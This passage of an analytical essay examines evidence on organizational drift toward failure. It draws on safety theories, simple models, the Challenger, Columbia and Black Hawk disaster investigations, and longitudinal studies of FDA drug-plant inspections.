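If Vaughan is right, enforcing the rules more strictly will not stop this kind of drift, because people are already following them. Someone has to compare current practice with the original standard and ask for a new justification of the whole difference, not just the latest step.

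The steps can also be so indirect that nobody decides to take them, as in Dekker's chronology of the Alaska Airlines jackscrew. In 1988 the airline scheduled the greasing for every eighth "A check", a routine inspection done every 125 flight hours, or once every 1,000 hours. It extended the A check interval to 150 hours in 1991 and to 200 in 1994. These changes applied to a whole package of maintenance, but they also lengthened the greasing interval to 1,200 and then 1,600 hours. In 1996 a new task card specified greasing every eight months, with no limit in flight hours.

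Reporting systems may miss such changes because drift alters what people consider worth reporting. Mechanics often greased the jackscrew at night, outdoors, from the basket of a lift truck, reaching through panels barely big enough for one hand. One wore a headlamp to see. Dekker points out that because they always did the job this way, there was no incident to report.

Scott Snook, a former US Army officer, developed a theory of "practical drift" from a 1994 case in which American fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over Iraq. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *The Anatomy of Drift* summarizes his explanation as uncoupling, in which local units adapt the rules to their own circumstances and so move away from the central design. These adaptations can work well while the units operate separately, but they become dangerous when the units suddenly have to work together, because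 each expects the others to follow the written rules. Snook's theory doesn't require cost pressure, so it could apply to an organization with plenty of money.

*Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) describes a hypothetical system that automatically guides an aircraft on a runway. In clear, dry weather, the operator might let the aircraft stray further from its intended path, or delay switching off the automation, so that more aircraft can use the runway. Either change breaks a commitment in the safety case, the written argument that the system is safe enough to use. If there are no accidents, the people involved may not regard the change as a violation, and they may relax another safeguard, so that the safety case no longer matches how the system is used.

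### Stretched systems and neglected maintenance

An improvement meant to make a system safer can also make it busier. When a new technology creates slack, people soon use that slack to get more work done. This idea is known as the law of stretched systems and is often associated with David Woods, an American safety researcher. In *Going solid*, Cook and Rasmussen (2005) credit it to Hirschhorn, whose version is that "every system always operates at its capacity".

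Cook and Rasmussen describe a large American hospital that had run out of spare beds. Staff could not move a patient out of the operating room because the recovery room was full. A patient in the recovery room was waiting for an intensive care bed, which was taken by someone well enough for an ordinary ward. The ward bed was taken by someone who was ready to leave but was waiting for a ride home from a relative, so a late ride could delay surgery. The hospital stayed this full for about five weeks. Nuclear engineers say that a boiler has "gone solid" when water fills it completely and leaves no steam to absorb changes in pressure. The hospital similarly had no empty beds to absorb delays.

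The hospital may save money this way, because it spreads its fixed costs over more patients. Cook and Rasmussen also think managers get used to it. In their version of the model, an organization sets its own limit some distance inside the real safety boundary. A well-publicized accident usually moves the limit inward. During long quiet periods, people cross the limit without harm, and it creeps outward. But some organizations keep the limit relatively fixed.

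The claim that every system runs at capacity is too strong as a law. Fire stations and reserve power plants sit idle much of the time because their owners deliberately pay for spare capacity. *Transgressing the boundaries* explains that Woods himself has a less fatalistic view of boundaries than Rasmussen. For Woods, pressure makes a system brittle, meaning that it performs badly near the limits of what it can handle. But a system may also be able to extend those limits as it approaches them, which he calls graceful extensibility. For example, a hospital may be able to open another ward and call in staff during an epidemic.

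Nelson Repenning and John Sterman, management researchers at MIT, studied a related problem in factories, which they call the capability trap (*Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, 2001). Managers who need more output can get it immediately by taking time away from maintenance and improvement, but the damage appears later.

Suppose a crew works 40 hours a week, spends 8 of them on maintenance, and makes one unit in each of the other 32. If it stops all maintenance, output rises from 32 units a week to 40. If the neglected machines then become 1% less productive each week, output stays above 32 until week 23. If the crew returns to its old schedule at that point, output drops further, to about 25 units, until the maintenance takes effect. A manager with a target to meet this month will be tempted to put off maintenance again.

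This makes neglect self-reinforcing, which fine-tuning doesn't have to be. It also misleads managers, because the cut appears to have worked, and they may blame the workers when output falls months later. *The capability trap* (2024), a summary of the article, recommends that managers learn to recognize the delay and escape the trap by investing, and notes that workshops teaching this led to successful improvement programs. The trap is therefore strong evidence of a danger in how people schedule maintenance, but not that decline is inevitable.

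Marais (2005) argues in *A New Approach to Risk Analysis* that organizations are tempted to put performance ahead of safety because they measure performance over weeks or months, while the benefits of safety work emerge over years and may consist of accidents that never happen. The conflict shrinks over a long enough period because accidents also damage performance. More resources or a better design can improve both safety and performance. If Marais is right, an organization that plans decades ahead has a financial reason to resist drift, but it may still drift if it rewards its managers every quarter.

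### Pressure against correction

In all these theories, some processes use up the safety margin and others restore it. A simple model shows how much safety depends on the balance between them.

Suppose an organization has a margin of 10 units and loses 0.5 units a year after allowing for all repairs and reforms. On average it reaches the boundary after

10 / 0.5 = 20 years.

Random good and bad years don't change this average, though they spread the outcomes out. If the random part of each year's change has a standard deviation of 1 unit, the time to the boundary has a standard deviation of about nine years. Now suppose that a second organization has the same margin and the same random variation but *gains* 0.5 units a year. Its chance of ever reaching the boundary is

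e^(−2 × 0.5 × 10) = e^(−10), or about 1 in 22,000.

A steady gain or loss is too simple, because people usually react more strongly as things get worse. An Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process, named after two physicists, allows for this. It describes something that random shocks keep disturbing while a force pulls it back, like a weight on a spring. If X is how far the organization is from its normal state, then

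dX = −θX dt + σ dW

where θ is the strength of correction, σ is the size of the random shocks, and dW stands for the shocks themselves. The pull grows in proportion to the deviation. In the long run, X varies around zero with a standard deviation of σ/√(2θ).

The average time that an organization starting from its normal state takes to reach a boundary h standard deviations away is

T = (√(2π) / θ) × ∫₀ʰ Φ(u) e^(u²/2) du

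where Φ(u) is the chance that a normally distributed quantity is less than u standard deviations above its mean. Because of the term e^(u²/2), a modest increase in the margin buys an enormous amount of time. The table assumes θ = 0.5 a year, which means that correction alone would halve a deviation in about 17 months.

| Margin in standard deviations | Average time to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 2 | 21 years |
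| 3 | about 170 years |
| 4 | about 4,000 years |

Doubling the margin from two standard deviations to four raises the average time before the organization reaches the boundary from 21 years to about 4,000. If cost pressure then moves the organization's normal state two standard deviations closer to the boundary, the average falls back to 21 years. If the pressure stays the same but correction becomes half as strong, deviations grow larger and last longer, and the average falls from about 4,000 years to about 230.

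The outcome depends on more than time in all of these cases. Even the organization with strong correction will eventually reach the boundary, but its hazard rate is constant once it has settled into its normal pattern, so its safeguards are not decaying.

The exact figures depend on assumptions that may not hold. The model includes only small, continuous shocks, but Cook and Rasmussen warn that tightly connected systems can make sudden large jumps. A hospital that has gone solid might cross four standard deviations of ordinary variation in one night. The model also assumes that the people making corrections know where the organization is and agree on where it should be.

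### What simulations of drift can show

Researchers have modeled this contest in more detail with system dynamics, a method for simulating feedback. They write equations for how quantities such as workload, accidents and inspection affect one another, then use a computer to calculate how these quantities change over time.

Morrison and Wears used the method to turn Rasmussen's diagram into a simulation. In it, pressure to improve performance gradually shifts the boundary of what the organization accepts, until the organization is at very high risk of a catastrophe. The simulation reproduced, in a variety of scenarios, the behavior Rasmussen had described. Further experiments suggested ways to make the organization safer, so even in this model, whether a catastrophe becomes likely depends on the settings.

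Marais and Leveson drew diagrams of common feedback loops without assigning numbers to them. In their diagram of complacency, strict oversight reduces accidents, the lack of accidents makes oversight seem unnecessary and expensive, and the organization cuts it, partly because of budget pressure. Risk rises, but accidents take time to follow, so the cut looks harmless at first. When accidents do follow, they create pressure for more oversight. This loop can produce repeated cycles of decline and reform rather than a one-way slide. Marais and Leveson add a second loop that would stop the cycle, in which the organization monitors risk directly and adjusts oversight to match, without waiting for the accident rate to change.

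Another diagram shows how safety goals slip. A safety program costs money immediately and takes time to work, so managers under pressure lower the goal to match what they have achieved. Each reduction makes the next one easier. Marais and Leveson propose tying the goal to an outside standard, which managers cannot lower as easily or as quietly.

Putting numbers on this second diagram shows which settings produce drift. Let M be the margin and G the goal, both starting at 10 units. Pressure removes p units a year. Correction restores a fraction c of the gap between goal and margin each year, and the goal slips by a fraction e of the same gap:

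dM/dt = −p + c(G − M)

dG/dt = −e(G − M)

Whenever the goal slips at all, the margin eventually falls at a steady rate of

p × e / (c + e) units a year.

With p = 0.5 and no random shocks, the results are as follows.

| Correction per year (c) | Slippage of the goal per year (e) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Reaches the boundary in 20 years |
| 4% of the gap | None | Reaches the boundary in 40 years |
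| 25% of the gap | None | Settles at 8 units and stays there |
| 25% of the gap | 5% of the gap | Reaches the boundary in about 103 years |
| 25% of the gap | 25% of the gap | Reaches the boundary in about 38 years |

The same pressure produces permanent stability in one row and failure in the others. A fixed goal prevents drift only if correction is strong enough, which here means closing more than 5% of the gap each year. If the goal slips even slowly, stronger correction only delays failure. Preventing it also requires someone to restore the goal, which the equations do not include.

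These results follow from the equations, so they can't show how common drift is. A model with constant pressure and slipping goals will produce drift, while one without the slippage and with enough correction will produce stability. A successful simulation shows that Rasmussen's assumptions are sufficient to produce the pattern he described. That is useful because verbal theories often don't imply what their proponents think they do, but it doesn't show whether real organizations meet the assumptions.

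Fitting a model to a real case doesn't solve this if researchers choose the case because something went wrong. The model may explain that organization well, but it is a poor guide to the average one. *Modelling and simulation of complex sociotechnical systems* lists seven earlier safety simulations found in a database search. Some develop general theories, while one reconstructs how conditions at the Westray coal mine in Canada could have led to a fatal explosion in 1992. *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems* (Dulac, Leveson and colleagues, 2005) applies its method to NASA's crewed space program, which had by then lost two shuttles.

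To estimate how common drift is, researchers would need to measure pressure, correction and changes in goals at many organizations, including ones that have had no accidents. Cook and Rasmussen wrote in 2005 that there were few research results on where organizations stand in relation to their boundaries. Measurement is difficult even in software, where companies record almost everything. Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen*, points out that many useful signals are shares of a total. If engineers spend a larger share of their time on new features, they must spend a smaller share on something else, and ordinary alarms can flag a safe trade-off of this kind as growing risk. Software also changes so quickly that a monitoring system may be out of date before the rare failure it was built to predict occurs. Krasnovsky proposes a way to track drift despite these problems, but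 we cannot yet learn from a proposal how often drift happens.

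## What do disaster investigations prove about drift?

Most of the evidence for drift comes from investigations of disasters, including the two behind Vaughan's and Snook's theories. Investigators' reports contain both facts recorded before the disaster, such as measurements and minutes of meetings, and explanations worked out afterwards, which are much easier to get wrong.

### Challenger's O-rings

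The shuttle's two booster rockets came in segments, and rubber O-rings about 0.28 inches thick sealed the joints to keep hot gas in. Each joint had a primary ring and a secondary one behind it as a backup. On January 28, 1986, the seal failed in a field joint, a connection between two segments of the rocket's casing. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and all seven astronauts died.

Engineers had inspected the rings after earlier flights, and an appendix to the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident lists what they found. It also records what managers reported at the flight readiness reviews, the meetings that had to approve each launch. The appendix's table covers every flight with erosion and gives the deepest erosion of a primary ring in each kind of joint.

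| Flight | Launch | Field joints (inches) | Nozzle joints (inches) | What the reviews heard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Nov 1981 | 0.053 | none | Nothing |
| 10 | Feb 1984 | 0.040 | 0.039 | "Acceptable" erosion |
| 11 | Apr 1984 | none | 0.034 | Nothing at the final review |
| 12 | Aug 1984 | 0.028 | 0.046 | "Allowable" erosion |
| 15 | Jan 1985 | 0.038 | none | "Acceptable risk" |
| 16 | Apr 1985 | none | 0.068 | Nothing |
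| 17 | Apr 1985 | none | 0.171 | "Closed" |
| 18 | Jun 1985 | none | 0.023 | Nothing |
| 20 | Aug 1985 | none | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 22 | Oct 1985 | none | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 23 | Nov 1985 | none | 0.039 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" at the final review |
| 24 | Jan 1986 | 0.004 | 0.011 | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

Managers first called erosion "acceptable" in March 1984. An analysis had put the "maximum possible" erosion at 0.090 inches, and in a test, rings with 0.095 inches of simulated damage had sealed at three times the motor's pressure. After managers had already called the erosion acceptable, NASA asked Thiokol, which made the boosters, to determine whether it was and, if so, why. The shuttle flew nine more times before Thiokol presented a full analysis to headquarters in August 1985.

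On flight 17, a primary ring eroded to a depth of 0.171 inches, almost twice the supposed maximum, and the secondary ring behind it eroded too. Within a week of learning this, the booster manager told headquarters that the problem was "closed". He relied on a higher pressure in the leak test and a new argument for accepting damage to secondary rings. Managers described later damage as within their experience, which now included the 0.171 inches.

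Engineers had predicted a maximum, a flight had exceeded it, and managers continued the flights. This is strong evidence for the normalization of deviance because NASA had adopted the limit and written the briefing charts before anyone knew the outcome.

But the record does not show a steady decline. The deepest erosion in a field joint before Challenger occurred on the second shuttle flight, and nobody mentioned it at the next reviews. Managers and engineers discussed the O-rings in most detail between February and August 1985, shortly before the accident. The joint had been dangerous almost from the start. The review process might have decayed, but it had already missed the problem in 1981.

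It is harder to establish why managers accepted the damage. *A qualitative systematic review on the application of the normalization of deviance* (Sedlar, Irwin and colleagues, 2023) quotes a booster manager who said that erosion was "accepted and indeed expected". That fits the charts, but he was explaining a decision that had already ended in disaster. The review also describes the eve of the launch, when engineers worried about a forecast of −1°C but had too little data to judge how the rings would work below 12°C. Managers told them to provide evidence for their concern, which in effect required them to prove that the launch was dangerous instead of requiring NASA to prove that it was safe.

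### Columbia's foam

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam up to 27 inches long broke off the shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch. It hit the left wing at more than 400 miles per hour, according to NASA (2013). The damage destroyed the shuttle when it re-entered the atmosphere on February 1, killing all seven astronauts.

Sedlar and colleagues note that foam had come off on at least 30 earlier missions, although the design requirements did not allow it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), the official inquiry, found that managers had come to treat foam loss as maintenance work between flights rather than a threat to the shuttle. Months before the accident, there was a large foam strike during another launch. NASA recorded foam loss as an "action item" instead of an in-flight anomaly and continued flying.

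Managers made those classifications before the accident. The board later attributed them to pressure to deliver part of the International Space Station on time. According to *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts*, schedule pressure led managers to accept substandard performance because it had not spoiled earlier flights. The deadline was real, but how much it affected any particular decision is a matter of judgment. CAIB's *The Accident's Organizational Causes* adds that safety staff often accepted critical risks without supporting analysis.

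Columbia is only partly independent confirmation of Vaughan's theory. According to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, a NASA history, Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares Columbia with Challenger. Both accidents also happened in the same program. The board had reason to look for organizational causes from the outset, because members of Congress had suggested a broad examination of human spaceflight rather than a search for the physical fault alone, according to the board's synopsis published by Spaceflight Now. An inquiry into the management of any large organization will usually find budget disputes and compromises, whether or not they caused the accident.

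### The Black Hawk shootdown

On April 14, 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters mistook two US Army Black Hawk helicopters for Iraqi aircraft over northern Iraq and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. The crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft, was controlling both flights. One official familiar with the investigations said investigators had found more than 130 mistakes, according to Leveson, Allen and Storey in *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*.

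Some safeguards had clearly weakened or never existed. After the mission changed in 1991, commanders abolished the post that coordinated the Army helicopters with the Air Force and did not replace it. Helicopter pilots later testified that, six months before the shootdown, they had complained about fighters repeatedly locking radar onto them. Commanders had also officially exempted the helicopters from waiting for fighters to search the area first, but nobody told the fighter pilots.

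Snook argues that units had drifted away from the rules as they adapted to local conditions. His theory fits one important practice. The AWACS controller for the route into the zone usually kept control of helicopters instead of passing them to the controller for the zone itself. Leveson and colleagues think this practice "had probably evolved over time" because it was more efficient. But nobody had written a procedure for controlling helicopters in the zone, so the crews may have been making up for a missing rule rather than drifting away from an existing one.

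Another explanation is poor discipline among the F-15 pilots. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), a review by Congress's investigative agency, describes how F-15 pilots at first ignored an order to break off an intercept. The director of operations responded, about a week before the shootdown, by reminding fighter pilots to report to the commander aboard the AWACS. The lead F-15 pilot did not report to the commander on the day of the shootdown. The official accident board, which had 42 days to investigate, did not know about the reminder. Its president also wrongly blamed the helicopters' identification code for the lack of an electronic reply to the fighters.

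The pilots' accounts cannot settle the question, because the pilots faced possible charges of negligent homicide and their explanations right after the shootdown differed significantly from those they gave a week later.

Peter Ladkin, who specializes in accident analysis, calls Snook's causal analysis "hopeless" in a mailing-list post titled *Comparing reliability predictions with reality* (Ladkin, 2025). For details, he refers readers to *Two Causal Analyses of the Black Hawk Shootdown during Operation Provide Comfort*, in which Ladkin and Stuphorn (2004) compared Snook's analysis with their own. They tested whether each event would have happened without its supposed cause. But they started from the executive summary of the accident board's report, so they may have repeated some of the board's mistakes.

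Ladkin also accuses Snook of using Rasmussen's idea of migration toward the boundary without crediting him. If so, Snook did not discover the pattern independently, and the shootdown illustrates Rasmussen's theory rather than separately supporting it. Ladkin does not deny that drift happens, and credits Rasmussen with observing that people almost always adapt their tasks to make them easier.

A comparison of two squadrons in the operation also complicates the idea that everyone drifts under the same pressure. The F-16 pilots had the helicopters' flight schedules because their squadron leader had made a special effort to get them. The F-15 squadron leader had not, because his pilots never flew low enough to expect to meet helicopters.

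### Did NASA fix its anomalies or stop reporting them?

Dillon, Rogers, Madsen and Tinsley (2013) counted the anomalies that NASA reported on shuttle missions before and after both disasters. According to Sedlar and colleagues' summary of the study, early missions had far more reports than the later missions leading up to each disaster. The researchers thought NASA had probably come to regard many anomalies as normal instead of fixing them.

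A falling count of reported anomalies cannot prove drift on its own. If crews and engineers report 60 anomalies on an early flight and 20 on a later one, NASA may have repaired 40 faults, or it may have repaired none and stopped reporting 40. The bathtub curve also predicts some decline as engineers correct a new machine's early defects.

Inspections can distinguish the two explanations. If engineers have fixed a fault, it should disappear from the hardware as well as from the reports. The O-ring fault was still present on flight 23, where both nozzle joints had eroded. The erosion was reported at lower-level reviews on December 2, 1985, but at the final review nine days later, the flight was reported as having no anomalies.

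The O-ring record also suggests a third explanation, that inspectors had not yet examined the rings. Flight 17 launched on April 29, 1985, but NASA did not discover the severe damage to its rings until late June, after flight 18 had flown. When reviewers assessed flight 18, they therefore did not know about the worst erosion so far, and nobody had decided to accept it.

Managers also affect how many anomalies people report. Design World describes another study, co-authored by Madsen, of uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010. People recognized more near misses when leaders emphasized safety and the importance of the project. A fall in reports may therefore reflect a change in leadership, and better leadership may reverse it.

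NASA clearly normalized the O-ring and foam faults, but two faults cannot show how much of the total decline normalization explains. A researcher could investigate this using NASA's *Shuttle flight data and in-flight anomaly list*, which arranges anomalies from most of the first 56 missions by the item that failed. For each item that dropped off the list, the researcher could check whether engineers had redesigned it or kept finding the same fault. But the list covers only the orbiter, the winged part of the shuttle. It leaves out the boosters and the fuel tank, where both fatal problems began.

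### A literature built mostly on cases

Sedlar and colleagues reviewed research on the normalization of deviance in dangerous industries. They searched four databases in February 2021 and kept 33 of the 147 papers they found. Twenty-one of the 33 relied on material that somebody else had already collected. The reviewers describe the literature as mostly conceptual. They did not assess the quality of the papers because the usual tools for judging evidence do not apply to conceptual articles and case studies.

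The review identifies seven recurring themes, including production pressure, leadership and a lack of bad consequences. One person coded the papers. The number of papers on a theme shows how often authors thought it important, not how much it contributes to accidents. For example, 11 of the 14 healthcare papers discuss production pressure, but many of their authors had read the same theories. The reviewers call their own model "preliminary and untested".

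This literature can still show that people in very different jobs describe similar experiences. Some of the studies also looked at ordinary work. In interviews, experienced pilots said they had become used to the risks of flying in bad weather. Researchers who observed and interviewed train drivers found that on some journeys the drivers routinely passed one caution signal after another. These studies are good evidence that safety sometimes decays in several industries. They do not give a rate of decay or show that a particular remedy would stop it.

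### What failures alone cannot reveal

The main weakness of the disaster evidence is that investigators choose cases because something went wrong. *Drifting into failure* (Pruchnicki and Dekker, 2013) describes the theory that accidents follow a period of gradually increasing, mostly unrecognized risk. Even if that is true of every accident, we cannot infer from it how often such a period ends in one.

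In a hypothetical group of 1,000 organizations, 20 have a disaster. Drift occurs in 80% of the organizations that have a disaster and in 80% of those that don't.

| | Disaster | No disaster | Total | Share with a disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drifted | 16 | 784 | 800 | 2% |
| Did not drift | 4 | 196 | 200 | 2% |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 | 2% |

The organizations that drifted were no more likely to fail than the others. But investigators who visit only the 20 disasters will find drift in 16 of them, and their reports will make drift look like a major cause.

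If instead only 98 of the 980 organizations without a disaster had drifted, investigators would still find drift in 16 out of 20 cases. But 14% of the drifting organizations would have failed, compared with less than 0.5% of the rest, so drift would make a disaster about 31 times as likely. Investigators can't distinguish between the two scenarios without also examining organizations that had no disaster.

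Harmless drift may be common. One paper in the Sedlar review states that shortcuts in the oil and gas industry rarely cause serious problems and often help a company meet its targets. If so, a manager who finds a shortcut learns little about the chance of a disaster without also knowing which safeguard it weakens.

Despite this objection, investigators can be right about the causes of a particular accident. Engineers can trace the breakup of Challenger to hot gas leaking through a failed seal without studying any other organization. They need to compare organizations only to claim that drift is common or that it usually ends badly.

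### Hindsight and the starting standard

People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was. This hindsight bias can affect which facts investigators select and how they judge them. Because a field joint failed on Challenger, the joint's history looks like a series of warnings. A manager reading that history in early January 1986 would have seen erosion of 0.053, 0.040, 0.028 and 0.038 inches, then eight consecutive flights with no erosion in the field joints. The manager could easily have taken this for improvement, but the weather could also have been the reason, since Thiokol had concluded after the unusually cold flight 15 that low temperatures made damage more likely.

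A limit set in advance offers some protection against this bias, because even someone who doesn't know about the disaster can see that 0.171 inches is more than the "maximum possible" 0.090.

But whether there was any drift can depend on the limit chosen. By the second flight, NASA had departed from a design that allowed no erosion, but it stayed within the 0.090-inch limit until flight 17. In Iraq, the helicopter crews broke the written order by entering the zone early, but they complied with the official exception to it. A written standard may also be a poor guide to danger. According to the Columbia board's findings, published by Spaceflight Now, the wing panels could withstand much harder impacts than their specifications required, but the foam still broke through.

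Defenders of the case studies can fairly reply that Vaughan worked largely from documents written before the launch, so hindsight could not have changed their wording. It could still have influenced which documents she chose, because she studied the O-rings after learning that they had failed. Defenders can also fairly point out that organizations without accidents rarely open their records, while an official inquiry can often compel people to provide them. Even so, the Department of Defense refused to let GAO interview key officials about the shootdown. Better access to records explains why researchers rely on disasters, but it doesn't make disasters a representative sample.

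The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins defends hindsight against Dekker's book *Safety Differently*. The book attacks the Swiss Cheese Model, which pictures safeguards as slices of cheese whose holes occasionally line up. Dekker questions the value of analyzing past accidents because the past cannot fully determine the future. In *Leveson and Dekker on Reason*, Hopkins (2023) replies that this confuses sufficient causes, which make an accident inevitable, with necessary causes, without which it would not have happened. Investigators look for necessary causes that somebody could have controlled, and Hopkins argues that hindsight is "a virtue, not a vice" for that purpose.

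Hopkins is right that prevention does not require predicting the future. NASA did not need to know how common drift is before redesigning the joint. But a law of decay does have to predict the future, so his defense offers it little support. If Dekker is right that analyzing past accidents is a doubtful way to learn about safety, then his own history of the Alaska Airlines jackscrew is doubtful evidence for drift.

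### A test that starts before the accident

Researchers could test for drift better by choosing organizations before anyone knows which will have a disaster. At the start, they would write down what each safeguard has to do and how large a decline would count as drift. They would then test the safeguards directly at fixed intervals, for example by planting a fault and recording whether inspectors find it. They would also need to keep tracking organizations that improve, merge or close, since dropping them could create a false trend.

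Other specialists could rate any anomalies for severity without knowing what happened later. NASA has worked on something similar. *Development of NASA's Accident Precursor Analysis Process*, by Maggio, Groen and colleagues, describes a method that connects anomalies on the shuttle orbiter with estimates of accident risk.

Researchers might need only a few dozen organizations to discover whether safeguards decline, because every test of a safeguard provides data, but they would need far more to discover whether decline leads to disaster. Suppose half of the organizations drift, and drift doubles the annual chance of a disaster from 1% to 2%. Over ten years, about 18% of the drifting organizations would have at least one disaster, compared with about 10% of the others. Researchers would have to follow nearly 500 organizations for the whole decade to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference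 at the usual 5% significance level.

Airlines are useful to study because they record many events less serious than accidents. Newswise reports that Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley used data from 64 US airlines between 1990 and 2007, rather than selecting airlines that had suffered a disaster. The airlines learned from some kinds of near misses but ignored others, so a company can correct one hazard while getting used to another.

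## What do studies that follow organizations over time find?

Some researchers have followed drug plants, rocket programs, factories and hospitals through both good and bad years. This avoids the main weakness of evidence from disaster investigations, which start with a failure and look backwards. The researchers often find decline, but in most cases they also find something that stops or reverses it.

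### Drug plants between inspections

The closest thing to a direct test of decay is *Decay, Shock, and Renewal* (2012), by the management researchers Gopesh Anand, John Gray and Enno Siemsen. They used inspection records from the worldwide pharmaceutical industry to test whether plants follow their quality routines less closely over time, a decline they called "process entropy". A routine might be cleaning a mixing tank the same way after every batch.

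The records come from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which grades each inspection as no action indicated, voluntary action indicated, or official action indicated. The last grade, the most severe, means the agency thinks regulatory action is warranted, according to *Scale and Capacity Limits in Decentralized FDA Food-Safety Enforcement* (2026), a study of food inspections that uses the same grades.

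Anand and colleagues related inspection results to the time since the plant's previous inspection. If routines decay, a plant should tend to do worse after a gap of four years than after a gap of one. Their model used the natural logarithm of the gap, so lengthening it from one year to two has the same effect as lengthening it from two to four. Decay in this model is fastest just after an inspection and then slows, whereas Mol and Liu drew curves that accelerate. But the slowing follows from the researchers' choice of the logarithm, so it doesn't prove that real decay slows.

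Anand, Gray and Siemsen's *Erratum* corrects the sign of one published estimate, from −0.037 to 0.037. The estimate describes how the effect of time differs at plants whose previous inspection ended in the voluntary-action grade, so the correction reverses the direction of that difference. The other estimates did not change.

The study found that the tendency to decay was widespread and that FDA inspections halted it. Plants also differed significantly in how much they decayed. Mergers appeared to cause decay, while acquisitions appeared to stop it. In the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Tendency of operational routines to falter is widespread but fixable*, Anand suggests that fights over who is in charge and fear of losing their jobs distract staff during a merger. In an acquisition, a healthier company usually buys a weaker one and may bring better quality control. Both explanations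 are plausible, but inspection grades don't measure whether staff were distracted.

Anand also says there that people "inevitably get complacent", but the study's results are more encouraging. Siemsen points out that some companies limit the erosion better than others, and wants researchers to find out why. One clue is that larger firms with several plants tended to decay less than firms with only one, as the economist Richard Manning notes in the Medical Industry Leadership Institute's *Better, But for How Long?* (2014). The same article lists ways for a company to renew its routines, such as mock inspections that involve senior managers.

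A plant can decline between inspections without getting worse over the decades. Suppose a plant develops two faults a year and fixes them all after each inspection. Inspectors who come every two years will find four faults each time, in the plant's first decade and in its fifth. If they come every four years, they will find eight. The number of faults they find depends on the gap between inspections, not on the plant's age. To detect a long-run decline, researchers would have to compare inspections decades apart that followed equally long gaps.

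The result is harder to interpret because the FDA doesn't choose plants at random. Jeffrey Macher, a researcher, found that a plant with an official-action grade is 13% more likely to face an inspection, according to Pharma Manufacturing. If the FDA returns sooner to troubled plants, many of the short gaps between inspections will belong to bad plants, which would hide decay. But if inspectors sometimes come after a long gap because of a complaint, decay will look worse than it is. The FDA's expectations may also rise between visits. A plant that changes nothing would then get a worse grade after a longer gap, much as the Key Bridge's protection became inadequate as ships grew.

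### What happened when inspections stopped

The COVID-19 pandemic provided a rough test, because the FDA paused its onsite inspections. *FDA's lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says* (Eglovitch, 2023) describes a study of inspections from 2012 to 2022 by Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, and colleagues. The article reports that even in 2022 the agency carried out 79% fewer foreign inspections and 35% fewer domestic ones than in 2019. In 2019, 14% of domestic inspections and 9% of foreign ones ended in the official-action grade. By 2021 both shares had doubled. Cuddy's team also found that regulatory adherence fell as the time since the last inspection grew, which agrees with the 2012 study.

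The doubling overstates the decay because the FDA changed how it chose which plants to inspect. Plants it inspected during the pandemic were nearly twice as likely to have a history of objectionable conditions as plants it did not inspect.

Still, the new criteria probably don't explain the whole increase. If they doubled the share of inspected plants with a bad history, that alone would double the rate of official-action grades only if plants with clean records never received one. But the FDA may also have picked the worst of the plants with bad histories, so nobody can calculate a rate of decay from these figures.

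### Do worse grades mean worse safety?

The best evidence that poor inspection grades reflect danger to patients, rather than just missing signatures on a form, comes from medical devices. *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* used seven years of data and found that inspection outcomes reliably predicted later product recalls, although less reliably when the same investigator kept returning to a plant.

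Recalls measure danger better than grades do, but they don't directly measure injuries. Shortages can also harm patients, and Manning cites a rise in US drug shortages from 154 in 2007 to 456 in 2012, with manufacturing quality problems as a key cause. But a strict inspection can also cause a shortage if the plant has to stop production, so more shortages don't necessarily mean plants have become worse.

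Air pollution allows a cleaner test because researchers can look at emissions as well as an inspector's opinion. Hanna and Oliva (2010), in *The Impact of Inspections on Plant-Level Air Emissions*, combined records of inspections, fines and emissions at American factories. On average, plants cut their emissions by 15% after an inspection under the Clean Air Act. This supports the idea that inspections change what a plant does, not just its paperwork. However, the study covers routine pollution rather than rare accidents.

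### A cycle of caution and forgetting

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015), Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied whole drug companies rather than individual plants. They first developed a theory from NASA's Challenger and Columbia accidents. In this theory, a serious error pushes an organization toward safety and away from other aims, such as innovation. The effect then weakens and other aims take over again, which leads to another error.

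UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* describes a test of the theory on all the companies that introduced FDA-approved drugs in the United States from 1997 to 2004. This is a stronger test than another reading of the NASA record would have been. Of the 146 companies, 48 had a serious error, meaning that the company withdrew a drug for safety reasons, the FDA refused to approve a new drug, or a drug's label gained a new boxed warning. After an error, companies applied for significantly fewer patents, tested drugs more, and published more scientific articles connected to new clinical trials. This extra caution later declined.

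These measures capture attention to safety better than safety itself. They are imperfect even as measures of attention, because a regulator may demand more tests after a problem, and a company that has just lost a profitable drug may have less money for research.

Eight years is also a short time in which to see a cycle repeat. If errors occurred at random and at the same rate across all 146 companies, we would expect only about nine to have had more than one. The true number could be higher if some companies were more prone to errors. Still, the data can show caution rising and fading much more clearly than they can show the same company repeating the cycle several times.

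Oscillation has very different consequences from steady decline. Suppose a company's chance of a serious error is 2% in the first year after an error and rises by one percentage point each year until the next error resets it to 2%. The company would have an error about every 11 years on average, and its long-run average risk would stay at about 9% a year as it aged. If errors never reset the risk, it would reach 51% a year by year 50.

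Either company would show the same steady decline during a quiet decade. To tell them apart, researchers need to compare the same point in successive cycles, such as the fifth year after each error. If safety is worse each time, the company's safety is declining overall as well as oscillating.

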